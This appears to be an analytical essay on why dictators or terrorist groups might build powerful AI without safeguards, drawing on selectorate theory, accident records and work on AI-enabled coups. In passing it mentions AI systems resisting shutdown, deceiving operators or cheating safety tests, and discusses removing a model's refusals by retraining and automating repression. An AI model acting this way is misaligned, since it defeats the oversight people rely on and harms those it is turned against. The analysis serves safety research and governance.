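# Why totalitarian rulers or terrorist groups might build powerful AI without safeguards

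## The argument, its premises and the kinds of safeguard

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns developers who want their systems to be safe but may fail, though a smaller part concerns people who would not try. A totalitarian ruler or a terrorist group might come to control very capable AI, see safety work as unnecessary or as an obstacle, and leave out protections that everyone else depends on. This argument is about incentives, meaning what such an actor would gain and lose by being careful, and it applies even if the actor is sane and understands the danger.

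### Powerful AI and two kinds of safeguard

Writers on the subject differ on how capable "powerful AI" must be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". According to a review of that essay on the forum LessWrong, *on the adolescence of technology*, the model also has every digital tool a person has, works on its own for indefinite periods, and runs in many copies at once. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. The argument applies to any system in that range, though the stakes are higher for more capable systems.

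An AI system's operator is the person or group that directs it and decides how to train and use it. A control safeguard is a measure that keeps the system doing what its operator intends. Control safeguards include testing, monitoring, containment and a working off switch. For example, engineers might give a system a long task in a simulated office, order it to stop halfway through, and check whether it stops. This test is useful to an operator whether they are cruel or kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists resistance to shutdown among the warning signs that researchers now look for.

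A public safeguard protects people other than the operator. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A safeguard of this kind only hinders an operator who wants such a weapon.

Researchers say an AI has "intent alignment" if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. A misaligned AI pursues goals its operator did not intend. Loss of control means that no human can correct or stop the system any more, and control safeguards are meant to prevent this. Public safeguards matter most when the system is working as its operator intends and carrying out an order to murder people.

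The closest match in the academic literature is the distinction in Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) between direct alignment, with the goals of the operator, and social alignment, with the goals of society and the welfare of everyone the system affects. In their example of a direct alignment failure, Ted wants a program that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data, but the program picks up the bias from names and addresses. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and keeps running it after learning that it is sharply increasing political polarisation. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wants but harms society. Korinek and Balwit remark that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for the creator of an AI system, whose main aim is to get the outcomes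 he wants for himself. They had ordinary businesses in mind, but a tyrant who ignores the public's safety is an extreme case of the same common problem.

The two kinds of safeguard differ in whom they protect, and from whom, but not always in their engineering. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same methods that stop a language model from giving bomb-making instructions can make it withhold historical facts or political opinions. China's internet regulator reportedly requires providers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre protects the government, so it is not a public safeguard, unlike a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, which protects strangers.

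There is also overlap in the other direction. A dictator may install an off switch to protect himself from his own AI, but it also protects his neighbours. The public therefore has an interest in the dictator's control safeguards.

### Rulers, terrorist groups and cults

Political scientists distinguish authoritarian from totalitarian regimes, although the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. The usual distinction goes back to Juan Linz, who argued in a 1964 article on Spain that a stable kind of regime existed between democracy and totalitarianism. Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* compares regimes by their pluralism, ideology, mobilisation and leadership. An authoritarian regime allows "limited, not responsible, political pluralism" and often leaves the economy and society a good deal of room. It has a characteristic mentality rather than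 a guiding ideology, it seldom tries to mobilise the population, and its leader's powers are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. A totalitarian regime has eliminated almost every independent organisation. It has an elaborate utopian ideology, it forces people to join its own organisations, and its leader rules without defined limits, so members of the elite are as vulnerable as anyone else.

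A totalitarian ruler has removed the bodies that might object to a reckless AI project, such as a partly independent army or business class. A ruler who believes utopia is within reach may also accept losses that a merely greedy one would not.

Linz and Stepan treat these categories as ideal types, which real governments only approximate. Very few come close to the totalitarian one. Of the 125 countries they examined after setting aside 42 steady democracies, only nine had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year from 1978 to 1987. They also describe a "post-totalitarian" range, in which some controls loosen and others stay. Czechoslovakia from 1977 to 1989 tolerated a few critics but kept nearly all the machinery of the party-state, while Hungary in the 1980s changed almost everything except the leading role of the party. Franco's Spain came close to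 the totalitarian type but fell short. The regime began with some pluralism, which Franco subordinated to his personal power, and Linz, in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, concludes that this personal rule "frustrated the creation of a true and modern totalitarian regime". Some scholars doubt that the line between authoritarian and totalitarian rule is sharp. Brooker, in *Non Democratic Regimes*, finds it difficult to define authoritarianism concisely in a way that includes both military and party dictatorships but excludes totalitarianism. An argument about "totalitarian rulers" therefore applies to most dictatorships only to some degree, if at all.

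A terrorist group is an organisation outside the state that uses or threatens violence against civilians for political or religious ends. Most such groups want something they would have to survive to enjoy, such as territory or a change of government. Doomsday cults want or expect the end of the world, and the dangerous ones try to bring it about. A group can be both, as was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum as its example of bioterrorists whom AI might make far more destructive. A terrorist group can also take territory and begin to govern, which gives it some of a ruler's interests.

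### Where the argument comes from

The idea that someone might deliberately make AI dangerous predates today's AI systems. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classified dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by which of four causes was responsible, giving eight pathways. People may make a system dangerous on purpose, as with cyber weapons, or by mistake, as with a bug or a badly chosen goal. The environment may also be the cause, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware. Finally, the system may become dangerous independently, by modifying itself.

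Yampolskiy thought that most safety research dealt with poor design and that malevolent design was the more important problem. He reasoned that a deliberate designer can include every other kind of fault, so an AI made malevolent on purpose must be the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. This argument shows how bad deliberate design could get, but not that a designer would want those faults. A designer who hopes to use the system has good reason to leave most of them out. Yampolskiy also did not estimate how likely any pathway was. A later survey, *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), notes that his scheme aims to cover every path regardless of its likelihood or the severity of the damage. The scheme has still been useful for classification, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) took it as the starting point for its own classification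 of causes because it was simple, comprehensive and much cited.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, listed eleven kinds of people and groups that might build such an AI, and called the list very far from comprehensive. It includes governments that want to establish hegemony or control people, doomsday cults that want to end the world by any means, militaries, corporations, criminals, and people who ignore caution because they deny that AI is risky. They thought that wanting to subjugate some group or gain an advantage over somebody would be motive enough, even for a maker who was not bent on destruction.

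The paper names two conditions that would make such a project easier. One is a lack of oversight, since a board of experts that reviewed research proposals could at least slow a dangerous project down. The other is secrecy, because a group that works on closed software and hardware, behind trade secrets or "national security", escapes outside scrutiny. Both conditions fit a closed dictatorship rather well. The paper acknowledges that openness is also risky, since freely available code might let people with little technical skill turn a safe system into a harmful one. But the paper is conjecture, with no data on whether any government or cult had such a plan, and a list of people with a conceivable motive is little evidence of how many would act on it.

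The contrast between purpose and mistake also leaves out an important case, the operator who does not want a disaster but knowingly risks one. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger list humans who "rationally" take a risk for private gain, alongside human error and human "terror", which covers hostile states and doomsday cults. They had the owners of large AI companies in mind, but a ruler rushing to build powerful AI also fits. They put AI that is aligned with a malevolent human organisation in a separate category, where the danger comes from the AI's obedience rather than from a malfunction.

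More recent work discusses these possibilities without settling how likely they are. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) warned that malicious actors could deliberately give autonomous systems undesirable goals. The Singapore Consensus describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional, and adds that humans could cause one by deciding to release highly autonomous systems.

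### Five premises and two conclusions

Neither of Yampolskiy's papers sets the argument about incentives out step by step. Written in full, it has five premises:

1. The actor can get powerful AI.
2. Safeguards cost time, money or performance.
3. The actor bears little of the harm that follows from leaving them out, or welcomes that harm.
4. Some safeguards block things the actor wants to do.
5. Nobody can compel the actor to keep them.

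The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which many governments could afford but few terrorist organisations could. Terrorist groups could more cheaply use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argued that as developers learn to get the same results from less computing power, more actors can build a given kind of model, even if the leading developers judge that kind uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it.

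The least controversial premise is that safeguards take time and resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pace of development that can push even commercial developers to put speed ahead of risk management. How much safeguards require is a separate question, and even a fairly callous operator may keep one that requires little.

The premise about harm covers both rulers and doomsday cultists, and an argument that works for one can fail for the other. A ruler may escape most of the damage because other people suffer it and cannot remove him. How much he would then spend on safety depends on his share of the total loss. A doomsday cultist, however, may want the damage to happen.

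As for compulsion, Korinek and Balwit propose to remedy social misalignment with a mixture of social norms, laws, taxes and prohibitions. This depends on a government with authority over the operator. A dictator who operates the AI himself also writes the laws, and a clandestine group is already breaking them. Even for companies in law-abiding countries, risk management was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to require some practices by law.

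All this might support a weak conclusion, that the actor will omit public safeguards, or a strong one, that it will omit control safeguards too. People who discuss the subject can easily confuse the two conclusions.

The weak version of the argument requires few assumptions. By definition, a public safeguard prevents harm to people other than the operator. If it also blocks something he wants, and nobody can make him keep it, he has no selfish reason to keep it in his own copy of the system. He may still keep it in everyone else's. A dictator does not want his subjects to get help with nerve gas, so he could remove the refusals from the version his security services use and leave them in the public version.

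The strong conclusion is harder to reach, because a control safeguard helps the operator carry out his plans. He would drop it only because of its cost, because he believed the system would obey without it, or because he did not care what happened if it disobeyed. The obvious objection is that a ruler needs an AI that obeys him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this point about AGI in general, arguing that operators cannot use it to establish a totalitarian dictatorship unless it is aligned with them, at least to some necessary degree.

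One of Yampolskiy's examples is an AI that the Islamic State, the jihadist organisation, has correctly designed and implemented to enforce Sharia law. He oddly classes it as a mistake, because not everyone would accept it as a good product. The Islamic State would have no use for a rule that stopped the system from helping to persecute people, so the weak conclusion holds. But the strong conclusion fails, because the group would still want to test whether the system applied the law as its own judges read it, and to be able to switch it off if it began sentencing the group's commanders.

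The argument could still hold for other actors. A cult that wants everyone dead might see no need for an off switch. A ruler who needs the system to obey him may still do too little to ensure this, because he is in a hurry or because his engineers are afraid to tell him that the system is not ready.

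## Why rulers who answer to few people may underpay for public safety

The argument about incentives assumes that a ruler who leaves out safeguards bears little of the resulting harm. Selectorate theory gives a reason to expect this. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it around the turn of the century and set it out at length in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory is about how leaders divide public money between policies that benefit everyone and favours for their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues had taxes, roads and bribes in mind, but protection from dangerous technology also benefits everyone, so their predictions should apply to it too.

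### Selectorate theory

The theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in office, since they can achieve little else without it. The selectorate is everyone who has some institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition may be close to half of it.

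*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples from less democratic places. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor consisted of 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but his winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and his own clan. Almost any Soviet citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the elite could easily replace a disloyal member.

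Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, model this as a mathematical game with repeated rounds. In each round the leader has a fixed sum to spend. She can spend it on public goods, which benefit the whole society, or on private goods for members of her coalition, such as monopolies and kickbacks, and she keeps the rest. A challenger then proposes his own coalition and spending plan. The leader loses power only if so many supporters desert her that she no longer has a winning coalition and the challenger has one. People outside both coalitions benefit from the public goods, but their opinion of the leader doesn't affect whether she stays in power.

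An example in the 2002 paper shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose the leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the society. If she needs only ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, which they would prefer. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, so they would rather have the public good. The switch comes at a coalition of 50, however large the rest of the population is. In a society of 10,000, the public good would be worth $200,000 in total, but a leader who needs ten supporters would still do better to give them the $1,000.

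Supporters in a small coalition also tend to be loyal. A challenger may promise a deserter a place in the next coalition, but nobody can hold him to it. In the model, a deserter's chance of getting one is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate 10,000, that chance is one in a thousand. Supporters who expect to lose everything if the leader falls will put up with a lot of bad government, so the leader can spend less on them and keep more for herself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that under many political systems, "good policy is bad politics". Totalitarian party-states may be an extreme case, since a mass party gives the leader a huge pool of replacements for a small inner circle.

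Most government spending provides both public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observe that national defence protects everyone, but that a leader can also award defence contracts to cronies without regard to quality or cost. A ruler might use an AI safety budget the same way, by founding a large institute and giving its jobs to the sons of generals. The size of the budget would then be a poor guide to how much protection it provided.

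The theory is about the size of a ruler's coalition, which only roughly matches whether the ruler is a dictator. On scales from 0 to 1, Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.40 for democracy but 0.75 for coalition size. The theory predicts that an autocrat who has to please many people will spend more on public safety than one who answers to a few officers.

### The share-of-harm rule

Selectorate theory predicts too little spending on public goods in general. A short calculation shows what this means for a single safeguard. A self-interested ruler should buy it only if:

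share of harm × fall in the probability of disaster × total loss > cost of the safeguard

The share of harm is the fraction of the disaster's total cost that falls on the ruler himself. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 unit, that it lowers the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the disaster would cost society 1,000 units. The expected benefit to the public is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units, which is ten times the cost. But a ruler who bears 5% of the harm expects to gain only 0.5 units, so he declines. His decision changes with his share:

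| Ruler's share of the harm | What the safeguard is worth to him | His decision at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | Buys it |
| 50% | 5 | Buys it |
| 10% | 1 | Indifferent |
| 5% | 0.5 | Declines |
| 0% | 0 | Declines at any price above zero |
| −5% | −0.5 | Declines even if it is free |

If the share is negative, the ruler gains from the disaster, perhaps because it would strike a rebellious province or a rival country. With a share of −5%, he would pay up to 0.5 units to remove a safeguard that somebody else had installed.

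Under this rule, a ruler with a small positive share would spend too little on safeguards, but not always nothing. At 5%, he would still buy the safeguard if it cost less than 0.5 units, or if the total loss were more than 2,000. In general, he would buy only safeguards whose value to the public is more than twenty times their cost. That would include some cheap and effective precautions but exclude many other worthwhile ones. If a disaster would also harm the ruler himself, his share of the loss would be much larger, so he would have more reason to prevent it.

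A ruler bears a share of the harm from a disaster if he is among the victims, loses tax revenue or loses office. The economist Mancur Olson thought revenue mattered a good deal, because a bandit who settles in one place and taxes it, rather than robbing it and moving on, gains an interest in its prosperity. Autocrats and elected leaders both seldom suffer much from a disaster in person, but angry voters can remove an elected leader, which raises her share of the harm.

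Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found evidence that in countries with large coalitions, a natural disaster has little effect on a leader's survival in office unless many people die. When many do, protests increase and the leader's time in office tends to be shorter. In countries with small coalitions, a disaster leads to more protests and a shorter time in office, but the number of deaths makes little difference. Quiroz Flores and Smith think that leaders anticipate this, and that it explains why many more people die in disasters in small-coalition countries.

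This result does not fit the simplest version of the theory, because a disaster does some political harm even to rulers with small coalitions. Unlike earthquakes, some AI accidents are preventable, so a ruler who feared protests would have a reason to prevent them, or at least to hide them.

Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, comes closer to testing the share-of-harm rule directly. He looked at how many sea-level stations governments install to help warn of hazards such as tsunamis. He found that leaders with large coalitions install more of them, but that leaders in all political systems install more when the capital is close to the coast, which puts members of the ruling coalition in danger. This is what the rule predicts. However, a coastal capital probably also means that more of the country's people and businesses are at risk, which may explain part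 of the effect.

### How bad news gets lost

The rule assumes that the ruler knows how much a safeguard would reduce the danger. Suppose the engineers in the example are afraid of him and tell him that the system is already nearly safe, so the safeguard would lower the probability of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, when the true figure is 1. The safeguard would then appear to be worth only 1 unit to the whole public. The ruler would decline it even if he bore 90% of the harm, because he would not know how likely a disaster was.

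Subordinates have good reason to mislead a ruler who can ruin them. In a more open country, a journalist may publish what engineers know, a court may order an inspection, and the law may protect an employee who complains. These checks often fail, but they can force a leader to respond to news he would rather ignore. Where the ruler controls the courts and the press, errors persist unless he wants to correct them. Two Soviet accidents show how this can happen.

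The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 had a design fault that Soviet specialists already knew about. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down would at first increase its power. Engineers had noticed this in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with reactors of the same family. The chief designer told the other plants and said that restrictions on withdrawing the rods would follow, but they never did, according to a 1992 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group. During a badly planned test, the operators at Chernobyl withdrew most of the rods and then pressed the emergency shutdown button. Soviet officials blamed the operators at a meeting in Vienna that August, and the advisory group largely accepted this account until more information came out.

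The response was also slow. Early reports from the plant described the reactor as intact. The authorities did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the neighbouring town of almost 50,000 people, until about a day and a half after the explosion. They announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, wrote twenty years later that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. If he was even partly right, Soviet leaders bore a much larger share of the harm than their earlier spending on reactor safety would suggest.

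In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. According to a second-hand account from Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. The state hid the accident from the public for more than a decade. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so officials could not admit to the leak without admitting to the programme. They blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

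Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, when he was president of Russia. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was then able to investigate, and published its results in *Science* in 1994. The team worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line.

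The Soviet leadership avoided most of the consequences of the Sverdlovsk accident by concealing it. The victims' families had no free press or independent court to turn to, and foreign governments had suspicions but little proof. A ruler who can hide accidents therefore bears a smaller share of the harm and has less reason to prevent the next one.

Democracies also hide accidents. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the British government withheld the full inquiry report for thirty years, although it told the public about the fire and banned the sale of local milk within days. Historians know a lot about the Soviet accidents partly because the Soviet Union collapsed and witnesses could speak freely. They may know less about accidents under regimes that survived. Two cases from one country are not enough to establish whether autocracies are generally more dangerous.

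### Statistical tests of the theory

The 2003 book reported strong statistical support for selectorate theory, but Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in its methods. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, so a test has to separate their effects. The book tried to do this by replacing each country's democracy score with the part that coalition size could not predict. This credits coalition size with everything the two measures have in common, and Clarke and Stone showed that it has the same effect on the estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out.

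Clarke and Stone then repeated the analysis with the actual democracy scores. Of the 70 estimates they checked, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone thought this estimate was more than four times too high.

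Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) reported new tests without the mistake, in which coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type. The new measure generally accounted better for 30 measures of what governments provide, even when the comparison included only non-democracies. This matters for the argument about AI, which depends on differences among autocrats as well as between autocrats and elected leaders. The book's original estimates are unreliable, but the later tests support the theory.

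In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 and got a less favourable result. They expected democracies to differ in policies that redistribute money, enrich the leadership or make the economy more efficient, but found no such differences. They did find that democracies were less likely to limit competition for public office. If this is the general pattern, autocrats govern much like elected leaders except where their hold on power is at stake. They might then spend a normal amount on preventing accidents and still reject any safeguard that protected their opponents.

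Fewer studies examine safety itself. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (McLean and Whang, 2020) examined technological accidents in countries under economic sanctions. Factories under sanctions run less, so they have fewer chances to go wrong, but companies also lose revenue and may cut safety spending. McLean and Whang reasoned that a government can prevent such cuts by enforcing its regulations, and that it has more reason to do so if citizens can easily vote it out. They found that accident damage rose under sanctions only in non-democracies.

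This design is useful because it compares how governments respond to similar financial pressure, rather than just comparing accident rates in rich democracies and poor dictatorships. It is also relevant to AI because a ruler under sanctions might have to build AI systems with less money. But countries do not come under sanctions at random, so the democracies and non-democracies being compared may differ in other ways that affect safety.

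Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, studied corruption rather than regime type. Corruption can cause accidents directly, for example when officials sell pilots' licences to people who cannot fly well, or favour big construction projects over maintenance because these offer more opportunities for bribes. Yamamura counted industrial, transport and other technological disasters in 98 countries, of which 86 or 92 entered the main regressions. The less corrupt countries averaged 1.17 disasters a year and the more corrupt ones 2.58.

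That comparison doesn't account for wealth or population. When Yamamura controlled for these, along with fixed differences between countries and changes over time, one extra point on a six-point scale of clean government was associated with about 9% fewer disasters. With a different index of corruption, it was about 20% fewer.

To try to rule out a common cause of corruption and disasters, Yamamura also used countries' legal traditions and religious make-up to predict how corrupt they were. Some of these estimates were seven to ten times larger than the comparable ones from his main method. They imply that a one-point improvement prevents more than three-quarters of all technological disasters, which is hard to believe. Legal traditions and religion may well be related to safety in ways unrelated to bribery. The smaller estimates are more credible, though they could be too low if corrupt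 governments hide more of their accidents. They support the idea that unaccountable government could make technology dangerous through corruption, but they do not show that dictatorships have more accidents than equally corrupt democracies.

The largest difference between regimes is in public health. McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, combined an international disaster database with scores for how democratic each country was in the year before an epidemic. Their preferred model covers 1,221 cases from 1963 to 2019, each a single epidemic in one country, and adjusts for population, region and urbanisation. It predicts about 67 deaths in an epidemic under the most authoritarian conditions and about 19 under the most democratic, or roughly 70% fewer.

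The estimate depends on what else the model includes. When McMann and Tisch added public health spending, the number of cases dropped to 782, and the effect of democracy fell by nearly half and was only weakly significant. They argue that this understates the effect, because democracies may spend more on health. That is reasonable, but the model that produced the 70% figure accounts for less than 8% of the variation in deaths, and only 43 of its 1,221 cases come from democratic countries.

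Secretive governments may also distort the records. The database includes an outbreak if it kills at least ten people, leaves at least 100 needing medical help, or leads the government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign aid. A secretive government may keep small outbreaks out of the records, which would make its average recorded epidemic look deadlier. It may also report too few deaths in large outbreaks, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

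McMann and Tisch also tested the parts of democracy separately. Fair elections, and legislatures and courts that can constrain the executive, were each associated with fewer deaths. Freedom of expression had no significant effect, perhaps because people can use it to spread false information and organise against health measures as well as to expose failures. This casts some doubt on the view that a free press keeps people safe. But an epidemic is hard to hide from the doctors who treat it, and journalists may matter more when the danger is inside a closed laboratory.

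Economic policy may also explain some of the differences between countries. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, a study of 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, found that pro-market reforms were associated with more major industrial disasters. *Dying for Globalization?* found a similar relationship between economic globalisation and industrial accidents in 137 countries from 1971 to 2012. An elected government that deregulates industry may therefore tolerate more danger than a dictatorship that does not.

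### Chinese coal mines

China's coal mines are the best evidence that an authoritarian government can greatly improve safety without becoming democratic. According to official figures, accidents in the mines killed almost 7,000 people in 2002 and fewer than 250 in 2020.

The government produced the figures, and mine owners and local officials have reasons to hide deaths, as some have done. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, accepts that the official data are not always reliable but concludes that they almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement. If the 2002 figure were correct and the true number of deaths in 2020 were ten times the official one, deaths would still have fallen by almost two-thirds.

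The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Wright attributes it partly to economic development, changes in the labour market and the financial health of the industry. Richer countries tend to have safer mines, whoever governs them. But he thinks the state's commitment and policies were central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

This is consistent with the share-of-harm rule, under which a ruler may pay for safety once accidents harm him enough or safeguards become cheap enough. Both may have happened in China, as disasters embarrassed the leadership and a richer industry could afford better equipment. But anyone could explain any improvement afterwards by assuming that the ruler's share of the harm had risen, so the theory is useful only if somebody can measure that share in advance, as Quiroz Flores did with coastal capitals. The coal mines do show that a government without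 competitive elections sometimes pays for the safety of ordinary people.

### From accident records to AI

These records are mainly evidence about whether rulers neglect control safeguards when other people would suffer from an accident. They provide much less evidence about public safeguards, such as an AI system's refusal to help with persecution. A government that fails to inspect a mine is careless with its miners' lives but does not want the mine to collapse, whereas a ruler who removes that refusal may want the persecution.

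Most of the statistics cover businesses that the government regulates but someone else runs. The government can blame a mining company for an accident and punish its managers. But if a ruler operates an AI system himself, any serious inspection might embarrass him or reveal what he uses it for. Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk are closer to this situation, since the Soviet state owned the reactor and the laboratory and decided what the public could know about them.

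The Chinese coal industry had advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers knew why miners died and had proven remedies, such as better ventilation and gas monitoring. The government could order mines to use them, then count deaths to see whether the orders worked. Nobody has such well-tested remedies for an AI system that deceives its operators. A serious loss of control might also happen without many smaller accidents to learn from first, so even a ruler who wanted to copy the success in coal might not know what to order.

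The problem of hidden bad news probably carries over to AI better, and may be worse there. The only signs that an AI system is unsafe may be ambiguous test results, which a frightened engineer can easily leave out of a report. Outsiders would also find the problem harder to discover. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout within two days of the explosion, but an AI system that cheated on its safety tests in a closed laboratory would release no fallout for other countries to detect.

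## Safeguards that block repression and personal rule

Making a safeguard cheaper might persuade a ruler who rejects it because of its cost, but it would not help if the safeguard stopped him from doing something he wanted to do. For example, a secret police chief who wants a list of dissidents has a reason to remove a safeguard that makes an AI system refuse to draw one up, even if the safeguard cost nothing to install.

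### Why rulers depend on willing people

Repression takes a lot of labour. People have to read letters, follow suspects, guard prisons and be willing to shoot at crowds. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people.

Some of those people may refuse. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces the government had assembled there did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 officers of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance to a coup by Soviet hardliners. The coup collapsed after three days.

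But conscience is an unreliable protection, especially for a minority that the ruler has taught people to despise. A refusal doesn't always stop a ruler. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead the Chinese 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and his army went in under other commanders. And often most people don't refuse. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, let his men opt out before he ordered them to shoot about 1,500 Jews. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men took the offer at once, though others dropped out after the killing began.

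The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups, that soldiers also want to avoid fighting their own side, so they support whoever they expect to win. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* how plotters exploit this. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals are behind them, or they call the generals to a meeting and say that everyone there has already agreed. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of the army may win this way, even if most of the rest prefer the old government.

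The same expectations keep an unpopular ruler in power, because soldiers who hate him will obey as long as they think their comrades will. His control can therefore fail suddenly. He also needs people outside the army. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that was so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

### How AI could replace people who might refuse

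In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out his policies. He has to give them reasons to obey, such as an ideology, and avoid orders that too many of them would find intolerable. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would have less need to justify his orders and could give ones they would have refused.

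Robot soldiers are the extreme case. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so they would give little help to a president who wanted to overturn it. But Davidson told Filan that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

A ruler could start automating repression without robots. Much of the Stasi's work was reading, listening and filing, and language models can already do a good deal of that. Soldiers and prison guards would probably be harder to replace than clerks and analysts, so for some time a ruler might be able to watch everybody with very few staff but still need people to make the arrests.

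In selectorate theory, a ruler spends less on public goods when his winning coalition, the group whose support keeps him in power, is smaller. Automation could shrink that coalition, because a general has little to bargain with if his troops are machines the ruler controls. The theory then predicts that the ruler would spend even less on protecting the public, including from his own AI.

Automation would also make plots easier to hide. Suppose a plan to cancel an election needs 300 officials, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plan needed only ten officials, that chance would rise to about 90%.

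An AI system that refused unlawful orders would restore the limit. If a president told it to falsify the election results and it declined, he would have to find people to do it and take the risks of asking them. In some ways the AI might be a better check than the officials it replaced. It has no family for him to threaten, and if every office runs copies of the same model, they may all refuse together. But this uniformity also helps the ruler, because he could remove the refusal from every copy by retraining one model, which would be far easier than retraining an army.

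This safeguard also depends on the law. In an established dictatorship, an order to arrest a poet may be legal, and a model that refused only unlawful orders would carry it out. Such a model would do more to stop an elected president from becoming a dictator than to protect people who already live under one. To protect them, it would also have to refuse some lawful orders, which is much more controversial.

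### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. It describes three developments that could help them, and each would require them to leave out a different safeguard.

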